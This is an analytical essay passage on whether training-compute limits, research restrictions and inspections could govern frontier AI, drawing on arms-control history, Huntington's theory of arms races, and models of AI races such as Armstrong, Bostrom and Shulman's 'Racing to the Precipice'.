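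In the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds while accepting that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Regulators can estimate it before a run begins and outsiders can check it, which isn't true of most alternatives. They recommended using it as a first filter to decide which models deserve tests and closer scrutiny, but not using it alone to decide what a developer must do. They also expected regulators to update thresholds and add other measures. On this view, flagging a harmless model leads only to some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and Hooker's example shows how that can happen.

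There is good evidence that compute tracks capability when methods stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. Within each family, each doubling of training compute multiplied this length by roughly the same factor, and the relationship was the same in both families. A compute count is therefore a good way to predict what one developer will gain from a larger run next month, but a much weaker way to compare that developer with a rival whose methods are unknown.

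Daley therefore proposes using training compute as an early warning, without capping capability. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished, when governments can still react. Daley considers this approach defensible in the near term but not permanently, because models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. Scher and Thiergart chose a limit on pretraining as a practical substitute for a safety standard that would be hard to specify. They also expected that agreements might later have to cover inference and post-training.

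A warning system can be less precise than a cap, but it has to flag mainly unusual runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been unusual in 2023, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI had enough chips to finish one in under two days, and a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about four and a half hours. If governments keep lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods, they will eventually receive notices of thousands of routine runs and struggle to pick out the dangerous one. They could keep a high threshold for scale and separately require developers to report surprising results from smaller runs, but inspectors can't verify those reports by counting FLOP.

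## Whether algorithmic progress can be monitored or limited

Limits on compute would last longer if governments could also monitor or slow the search for better algorithms. This may be difficult because algorithms are small, easy to copy and hard to distinguish from permitted work. A researcher can remember one and recreate it for a new employer, and a spy can copy it without taking the original.

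### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a similar problem. It bans developing, making and storing biological agents except in types and amounts that peaceful purposes justify. Vaccine laboratories also keep dangerous germs, so whether a laboratory complies depends largely on what its scientists intend to do with them. The convention has no inspections, but a government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

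The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this credible for years. Western governments learned how big the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. He also told them that Soviet scientists were engineering bacteria to resist antibiotics. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied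 everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme the following year.

This is strong evidence that a state can hide weapons research behind civilian work for more than 15 years, even when it also has factories to hide. It is weaker evidence that inspections would fail, because there were none. Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add them, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. This is the transparency-security trade-off again, and it would probably be worse for AI methods.

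### Limiting ideas by limiting tests

Nuclear weapon designs are hard to inspect, but governments have limited nuclear tests instead. The surest way for designers to find out whether a new warhead works is to explode one, which is hard to hide. A test ban therefore restricts improvements in warhead quality by prohibiting something outsiders can observe. A cap on the compute used for AI experiments would be an attempt to limit algorithmic progress in the same way.

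Small underground explosions made nuclear test bans hard to verify. A test in the atmosphere released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect far away, but an underground test might produce only a tremor. Many tremors could have been either small tests or earthquakes, and inspectors would have had to drill for radioactive material at the site to be sure. This uncertainty led to the dispute in early 1963 over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The United States had once wanted 20. Nikita Khrushchev seems to have offered three because he mistakenly believed an American negotiator had said that about three would be enough. The Soviet side also refused to discuss how inspections would work, such as how large an area a team could search, until the two sides had agreed on the number.

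In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside its territory. Underground tests remained legal. The United States went on to carry out roughly 700 more tests, about twice as many as before the treaty. Some were for the compact warheads that later let one missile carry ten. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima explosion. American officials then accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because they had not allowed enough for differences in rock between the Soviet and American test sites. The limit did not stop the United States from developing a submarine warhead of more than 400 kilotons in the 1980s, because designers could test at lower yields and extrapolate. AI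 developers similarly use small training runs to predict the results of large ones.

Weapons laboratories can continue much of their work even under a complete halt to nuclear testing. The design of the Hiroshima bomb was so simple that the United States used it without a full test. Since the country stopped testing in 1992, its laboratories have simulated explosions on supercomputers and experimented with amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. By early 2020 it had deployed a low-yield version of an existing missile warhead without testing it. But American designers could draw on data from about a thousand earlier explosions. A country without such data would find it much harder to build a compact modern warhead, and even the American laboratories would struggle to be sure that a radically new design would work. Limits on AI experiments would probably also favour developers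 who had already run many of them.

A ban on nuclear tests is also easier to monitor than a limit on AI experiments would be, because no nuclear explosion is permitted and a monitor only has to show that one occurred. A monitor of AI experiments would have to distinguish them from permitted work on the same chips, such as customer service and medical research, and many of the experiments are tiny.

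### How much compute new methods have needed

AI laboratories use a great deal of compute for research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute the year before, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of the models it released. A cap on a company's total compute would therefore limit its experiments, whereas a cap on the size of each run might hardly affect them. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete about 21,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed.

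*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that went into two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and, where possible, recorded the combined speed of the chips. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of FLOP, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and so didn't need a full training run to show that they worked. Some of these still needed hundreds or thousands of chips for a short time.

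About half of the innovations could have been developed under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. The transformer, probably the most important innovation on the list, required only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in little more than a day. A method for predicting several tokens at once required the most compute, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a year's work for 30 H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to do so in rival states.

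The study has several limitations, some of which make caps look less effective than they would be. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and a laboratory may try many ideas for each one that works. The papers may also leave out later checks that a method still helps in large models. Those checks matter for the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. A researcher under a tight cap might have invented it without realising how good it was. But researchers with fewer chips would also stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for ideas that needed less compute to test, so they could have managed with less compute than was actually used. The list also excludes reinforcement learning and whatever closed laboratories have kept secret.

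Among algorithmic innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps near those levels might slow progress. But researchers may have used more chips partly because they had more, so governments could easily overestimate how much computing power innovations require.

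### When AI does the research

A chip registry can't track the thinking of human researchers, but research done by AI systems uses chips, so inspectors could in principle measure some of it as laboratories hand over more of their research to AI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February, according to a company estimate reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The exact percentage may not mean much, because Anthropic's own models did the rating and people still supervised the work, but a rise that steep is hard to dismiss. According to The Decoder, one scenario Anthropic has described is an AI that improves itself at a pace limited only by compute. In that case, a limit on chips would also limit the search for new algorithms.

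The amount of compute involved may be too small for this to help much. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second, day and night, using a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second, at the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If an H100 manages 10% of its peak speed, it can run ten such agents, ignoring the compute needed to process what they read. A company could therefore run 10,000 agents on 1,000 H100s, or 0.06% of OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of 2025. To keep a company below that number of agents, inspectors would have to know what nearly every chip was doing. They could require the company to keep the agents' transcripts, which might record much of the reasoning behind a discovery, but reading them would reveal the discovery to the inspectors.

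AI models may also get more out of each experiment than human researchers do. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. Both designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the work. The 24 experts had relevant research experience, had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and were paid to spend four to 16 hours reviewing the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline, and the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

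If that trend lasted, a laboratory could offset a 90% cut in its experimental compute within ten months. A cap would then have to fall much faster than one that only offset the usual threefold annual gain in training efficiency. But the trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks. The experts also couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments, which researchers at a frontier company presumably can. Choosing experiments is also only part of developing AI. AP (2026) reported that METR, the non-profit that analysed OpenAI's loss record, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a large change but far less than the sixteenfold annual gain the trend implies.

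### Assessors inside the companies

METR could make that estimate because Anthropic gave it internal access. Public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so outsiders need evidence from the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

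The first results suggest that outsiders can follow progress in methods, at least when a company cooperates. They can also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

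Other developers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, because the evidence needed to judge progress in methods is often what a competitor would most like to have. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so it worked somewhat like an information barrier in a warhead inspection, which shows a result without revealing the measurement. The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on an American non-profit that an American company had invited in and could presumably ask to leave. A treaty would need assessors whom both governments trusted, and those assessors would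 still learn the secrets.

Companies can't easily keep secrets from their own staff either. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik revealed what satellites had missed about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but by then it was more than 15 years old. An AI project might need far fewer people and finish in months, so potential informants would have less time to come forward. Whistleblower rewards and offers of asylum would make them more likely to do so, but no one knows by how much.

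### A draft treaty that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines most of these approaches. The paper, published in November 2025, is by Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards AI much smarter than people, perhaps for decades, while existing AI stayed in use.

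| Activity | Rule | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned | Chip registers and constant monitoring of declared sites |
| **Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP** | Banned | The same |
| **Training runs from 10²² FLOP up to these limits** | Allowed with prior approval | Inspectors see all code and data; only methods on an approved list |
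| **Training runs below 10²² FLOP** | Allowed without a report | None |
| **Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents** | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites | Sales records, intelligence and inspections |
| **Research that advances general AI or weakens verification** | Banned, or allowed under monitoring | Interviews, job tracking, resident auditors and whistleblowers |

The limits on clusters and training runs are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming fast number formats and 50% utilisation. Governments would have 120 days to find larger clusters and either move them to declared sites or place their existing sites under monitoring. Inspectors at the monitored sites could combine cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs, and could have the chips switched off if they remained unsatisfied.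 The treaty's technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but this would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments agreed to it.

Compute limits alone would have done little to prevent past discoveries. All 36 innovations in Barnett's list took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and 24 took less than 10²², so their discoverers wouldn't even have had to report them. Of the 23 for which he could establish chip speed, 15 used chips with a combined speed no greater than that of 16 H100s. This helps explain why the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods designed to avoid monitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted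 projects to ban and which to allow under supervision, and each government would have to punish violations at home.

The most promising check is probably the list of approved methods. Inspectors could look for a new idea in the code of a training run, so they wouldn't have to catch researchers coming up with it. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run above 10²² FLOP in writing. They could also test the resulting models, which would give some warning if a fixed amount of compute was producing more capable AI than before. But a developer could save a new method for a secret run. Inspectors would also see a lot of valuable code and data, though nobody could legally use it to build a frontier model during a halt.

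Checking on people would be more difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and suspect that only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. But a researcher's own government could supervise the interviews, which would discourage honest answers. Any country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and if the treaty's council approved it, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto investigations under the Biological Weapons Convention, and a refusal would be suspicious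 but wouldn't prove a violation.

If a country kept violating the agreement, others could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

### Objections to restricting research

The authors say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because better methods would otherwise erode a limit on compute until ordinary home computers became dangerous. A sudden advance might come without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. This is a good argument that a compute cap can't hold for decades by itself, but it doesn't show that a research ban would work. Governments that wanted only a few years' delay might not need one.

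The main practical objection is that a few researchers with common hardware could secretly work on a new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues concede that checking for this would be difficult and would need continual improvement. They reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a line of work that nobody may fund, publish or teach should lose most of the people it needs. That seems right for companies and universities. A ban does much less to stop a government that breaks it, since the government can support the work itself, as the Soviet Union did when it gave its programme legal cover, generous funding and thousands of scientists.

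Even honest scientists would struggle to separate general research from specialised research. A faster way to train a model of proteins may also work for a chatbot. Safety research can also be hard to separate. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models do what people intended, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. An office that approved too many projects would let algorithmic progress continue, while one that approved too few would delay useful science and probably lose the support of scientists, who are among the people most likely to notice violations.

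Supporters of a ban can point to precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The draft also cites cryptography, which is a less encouraging example. Until 1996, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but encryption software spread around the world over the internet anyway. AI methods are more like cryptography than nuclear weapons because people can copy and run them without rare materials, although large models still need many chips.

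The powers needed to monitor researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence if there is no agreement. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close will find this argument weak, since the surveillance would begin immediately. The draft recommends narrow powers and shared control between governments. Those safeguards would work best in countries with independent courts, but China, whose participation is essential, doesn't have such courts.

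The draft may also be out of date already. It was meant to halt AI development before AI could do much of the research, and it judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable of that. If Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 is even roughly right, a treaty signed now would have to control what existing models work on as well as the training of new ones. The draft acknowledges that this would take more invasive measures. Its limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would also have to be reconsidered, because a cluster of that size could run 160 of the research agents described earlier.

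## Huntington's case that races in quality are safer

A treaty that limited compute but not research would push AI developers to compete through better methods. The best-known argument for welcoming such a shift comes from Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958). He agreed that governments can limit numbers of weapons more easily than scientific progress, but thought that races in numbers were more likely to end in war than races in quality.

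### The argument

Huntington defined an arms race as a peacetime competition in which two states or coalitions each arm in response to the other. A race is quantitative when states build more of the weapons they already have and qualitative when they replace them with better ones, though most races involve some of both.

A race in numbers is like a marathon of unknown length. The state with more money and determination eventually pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead, so the other may decide to attack before it falls too far behind. The race also takes a growing share of each country's money and men. Governments stir up hostility towards the enemy to justify the sacrifice, and in the end the public may prefer the risk of war to further preparation for it.

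A race in quality is more like a series of 100-yard dashes. Each new weapon makes the old ones less useful, so both states start again nearly level, and frequent innovation keeps them close to parity. Huntington expected parity to make war less likely. He also thought neither state could keep a new weapon to itself for long. Laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and a weapon takes years to build in quantity, so the rival has time to find out and follow. The Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. Because new weapons replace old ones, military budgets need not rise much. The race also involves scientists more than the general public.

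On this view, a treaty limiting numbers has the useful side effect of pushing rivals to compete in quality, whereas a treaty against innovation would push them to compete in numbers. Huntington feared that a ban on intercontinental missiles might be disastrous if the superpowers responded by building more aircraft and bases.

In his formal conclusion, Huntington made the more cautious claim that a quantitative race is more likely to come to a definite end, which could be war, an arms agreement or victory for one side. Argentina and Chile ended their race in 1902 by limiting their navies, largely because neither could afford to go on. Someone who wants an AI treaty could therefore cite Huntington in favour of a race in chips, since its costs might lead both sides to negotiate.

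### Ironclads and Dreadnoughts

Huntington's best evidence comes from two naval races against Britain.

| | Britain | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Sailing ships of the line, 1852** | 73 | France, 45 |
| **Steam ships of the line, 1858** | 29 | France, 29 |
| **Ironclads built or under construction, May 1861** | 7 | France, 15 |
| **Ironclads, 1866** | 19 | France, 13 |
| **Older battleships, 1908** | 63 | Germany, 26 |
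| **Dreadnoughts authorised by 1908** | 12 | Germany, 9 |

For nearly a century before 1841, the French navy was about two-thirds the size of the British one. France couldn't outbuild Britain, but in 1850 it launched a fast steam-powered battleship, the Napoléon, and by 1858 it had as many steam battleships as Britain. When Britain pulled ahead again in steam, France turned to ironclads, warships with iron armour. The British Admiralty kept building wooden ships through 1860, and in 1861 it made the largest request for timber in its history. France matched or exceeded Britain in ironclads until 1865, but then Britain's greater industrial resources restored its old lead of about three to two.

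The Dreadnought, which Britain completed in 1906, had more big guns than any earlier battleship and outclassed them all, including Britain's own. Britain outnumbered Germany by 2.4 to one in the older ships but only by 1.3 to one in Dreadnoughts. German planners had wanted a fleet just strong enough to inflict heavy losses on an attacking British fleet, but now they began to hope for parity. They came closest in 1911, with 64% of British strength. Huntington thinks Britain was right to build the Dreadnought first, because the United States and Germany were already moving towards similar ships.

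These cases show fairly clearly that innovation can wipe out a lead in numbers, and that the stronger side regains it if it has more industry. They are less convincing evidence that races in quality are safer. Huntington mentions elsewhere in the essay that England had invasion panics in 1851–53 and 1859–61, when France was introducing steam and armour. In 1909, Britain ordered four extra Dreadnoughts because of unfounded suspicions that Germany was building faster than it admitted. Huntington also points out that British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09. But those years end just before the Dreadnought race became expensive, and spending soon passed £40 million.

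### Twelve finished races

Huntington listed 13 arms races since 1840, of which the American–Soviet one was still under way. Of the other 12, five ended in war, and by his dates these lasted about five years on average. Three ended in arms control after an average of about 11 years, and four petered out after about 20. The comparison is biased in favor of his claim that war is more likely early in a race than late, because a race can last 20 years only if the rivals don't fight in the meantime.

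Huntington did not sort the whole list into quantitative and qualitative races. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor added a table with those labels, based on the judgments of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. Counting the finished races by the editor's labels gives this result:

| | Ended in war | Ended without war |
|---|---|---|
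| **Quantitative only** | 4 | 2 |
| **At least partly qualitative** | 1 | 5 |

The pattern fits Huntington's thesis, but if the type of race made no difference, a result at least this favourable to him would still occur about 12% of the time. The cases also aren't independent. The five races that ended in war all ended in one of the two world wars, and four of them involved Germany. The editor counts the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, although the two countries were at war two years later. If that race were counted as ending in war, four of the six races in quantity and two of the six races in quality would have ended in war.

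Gray (1971), in *The Arms Race Phenomenon*, found the evidence "somewhat suspect" because Huntington counted only races between two sides, and a broader definition would produce many more races. The two-sided model also fits AI poorly, since American companies are racing each other as well as China. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, suggested that the concept of an arms race might be mainly a metaphor, because nobody had a reliable way to tell one from ordinary peacetime preparation.

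Later researchers used larger samples. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes between states in an arms race had led to war, compared with three of 71 other disputes. Paul Diehl measured arms races differently in 1983 and found that three of 13 disputes with an arms race had led to war, compared with nine of 73 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tried several measures and sets of disputes and found a positive link every time. In one comparison, 26% of disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 8% of those without. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that the link could still be indirect or spurious. For example, states that expect to fight may arm first. This research also relied heavily on military spending to identify arms races, so it provides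 little evidence about whether numbers or quality made them dangerous.

In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, Jennings (1974) tried to separate quantitative races from qualitative ones. Jennings called a race quantitative if both sides' armaments grew by at least 5% a year for three years, and qualitative if new weapons replaced old ones about every five years. By the first test, the superpowers raced intensely from 1949 to 1953 and moderately from 1961 to 1968, while the competition gradually became more qualitative. American fear of war peaked around the start of the Korean War and mostly declined afterwards. Jennings took this as qualified support for Huntington, but the Korean War could explain both the spending and the fear of the early 1950s.

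### How better weapons can make war likelier

Multiple-warhead missiles only partly fit Huntington's argument. They were a qualitative improvement, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own within a few years of the United States, much as he would have predicted, but they also gave each side a reason to fire first.

*Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) uses a model of a missile war to show that a qualitative race can make crises less stable. It concludes that the superpowers' build-up in numbers had reduced the chance of war and protected both sides against improvements in weapons. To illustrate with invented numbers, if better guidance let an attacker destroy 90% of the other side's missiles instead of 50%, a state with 1,000 missiles would still have 100 left to retaliate with, but a state with 50 would have only five. *Arms Races and War Initiation*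 (Mayer, 1986) objects that the model rests on questionable assumptions about when states would launch a nuclear attack and what the war would be like. The model therefore doesn't establish that races in numbers are safer in general, but together with the history of multiple warheads it makes Huntington's reliance on parity look too simple.

Races in numbers can also settle down without a winner. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) modelled two equal states that keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength, they stop at three units each, because a fourth would give one state only 1.33 times the other's strength. A race between unequal states may end in war. Fearon finds some tendency for such a race to become more dangerous as it continues, contrary to Huntington's view that the early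 years are the most dangerous.

Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, raised two further objections in a commentary on the 1987 reprint. He thought Huntington had overlooked the possibility that the technologically weaker state would pull ahead, and that a determined government might use such a lead before its rival could catch up. He also thought the greatest danger was a war nobody wanted, which parity would do little to prevent. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks instead whether arming is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. On that view, neither kind of race is safer as a rule.

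### Chips as shipyards

Huntington's argument works less well for AI because a new training method usually runs on chips that the developer already has. The Dreadnought devalued Britain's old fleet. Suppose it had instead been a free modification that tripled the fighting value of any battleship. Britain's 63 older ships would have been worth 189 unmodified ones, and Germany's 26 would have been worth 78. Britain would still have led by 2.4 to one, and the gap would have grown from 37 ships to the equivalent of 111. Britain would have led by more than seven to one if it alone had known about the modification, but Germany would have been ahead if only Germany had known.

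When everyone learns a better AI method, the rival with more compute therefore keeps its proportional lead, or extends it if the method, like the transformer, helps most in large training runs. A secret method can multiply that lead or reverse it. In either case, the tendency towards parity that Huntington described is much weaker.

A new method makes older trained models obsolete, but not the chips used to train them. In a closer naval analogy, models are the ships and chips are the shipyards. The Dreadnought made old battleships obsolete but not the yards, and Britain's yards kept it ahead. Rebuilding a fleet took years, but a developer with plenty of chips can train a new model in months, so a weaker rival that caught up through a better method might soon fall behind again. New generations of chips come closer to Huntington's pattern because they devalue older chips. But restarting the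 race this way helps China little while it can't make or freely buy the best chips.

More efficient training still levels the field somewhat. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe an access effect, which lets more developers afford to reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, which lets those who could already afford it go further. They expect developers with the most compute to reach new capabilities first and others to follow after a delay.

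The delay depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, both use the same methods, and neither gets more chips. If efficiency triples each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level in about 25 months. Ho and colleagues estimated a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which gives delays of 47 and 17 months respectively. Faster innovation therefore shortens the delay, even though the leader still has ten times the compute.

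Whether this makes anyone safer depends on the danger. If the danger is a particular ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, the access effect gives that ability to more actors. A shorter delay helps if the danger is one state being far ahead, unless the leader can do something decisive before others catch up.

Huntington's point about burdens doesn't apply well to AI either. Data centres need a lot of money and electricity, but they don't need conscripts, and a government can equip them without making its people hate a foreign enemy. A race in compute therefore lacks much of what made races between mass armies dangerous. Better methods also haven't kept spending down the way Huntington expected new weapons to, since developers have kept buying chips rapidly as efficiency improved.

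### Whether AI laboratories still innovate together

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons are much harder to imitate now than when Germany matched the Dreadnought, because weapons have become so much more complex. They point to China's struggle to build jet fighters as good as American ones. Chip factories are probably hard to imitate for the same reason, but training methods are easier to copy.

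The spread of reasoning models is a useful test. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, but hid most of the model's reasoning and published little about the method. Google released a reasoning model that December. On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published papers describing how they had trained theirs with reinforcement learning. Anthropic released one in February. Companies in two rival countries had therefore built reasoning models within about five months of each other, which looks very much like Huntington's simultaneity.

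But these were not fully independent discoveries, because o1 had shown everyone that the approach worked. A government project that released nothing would not give rivals that hint. OpenAI's real head start may also have been more than a year, since the press reported on an early version in November 2023. Later evidence is harder to interpret. The seven-month average lag of Chinese models through 2025 suggests that methods were still spreading quickly. But if Anthropic is right that it trains models more efficiently than its peers, some useful methods have not spread.

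Even a gap of a few months may be too long for Huntington's argument. He relied on the years it took to get a weapon from design into service, during which news of it was bound to leak. The extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 would have taken about three days on a cluster the size of the one that trained V3. A developer with a working method may be able to use the results before a rival learns that the method exists.

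Huntington also judged arms races by whether they led to war. He could accept an indefinite race in quality because he saw it as a substitute for fighting. By that standard, a race in which two rivals stayed level would be acceptable even if both built AI systems they couldn't control. The employees who called in July 2026 for ways to pace automated research would not accept such a race, because they were worried about the AI itself.

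A cap on compute would make parity more likely in one respect. If both sides had the same number of chips, they would be equal when they used the same methods, and neither could gain more from a new method by running it on more chips. But a side with a better secret method would be ahead, and inspectors who counted chips would not detect its lead.

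## Whether visible compute makes an AI race more stable

Huntington expected rivals to be less likely to fight if they stayed level. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which AI rivals may have the strongest reason to neglect safety when they know they are level. If the model is right, inspectors could make the race more dangerous by giving both sides an accurate count of chips.

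### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity", so with an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

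For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, not even their own** | 0% |
| **Only their own capability** | 33% |
| **Both capabilities** | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take greater risks. The damage is limited because a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When both teams' capabilities are known, the leader can't set its safety level higher than its lead without letting the other team overtake it by dropping all precautions.

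Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.95 and the risk is 5%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and the risk is 90%. If the capabilities are instead 1.3 and 0.2, knowing both cuts the risk from 35% to zero, because the stronger team knows how far ahead it is. Averaged over all possible pairs, knowing both capabilities increases the risk in this example. It can reduce the average risk when there is less enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1, the average risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both.

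A chip register would reveal only part of a rival's capability, because it would not cover methods. The model also has no treaties, so teams that discover they are evenly matched can only race harder. Real governments that discovered this could instead agree to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

### When luck helps decide the winner

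Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

Here m is the race's "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model.

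This change can reverse the conclusion. With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At lower values of m, luck matters more, so two evenly matched rivals gain little by cutting corners and soon restore their precautions. A state that knows it is weak but can't see its rival's strength keeps cutting corners for longer.

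Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. By that standard, a race in computing power is probably more decisive than a race in algorithms, because a larger run with familiar methods gives fairly predictable results. This is a problem for the argument that visible compute is stabilising, because counting chips is most useful when capability follows predictably from them, which is also when it is most dangerous for close rivals to know how close they are.

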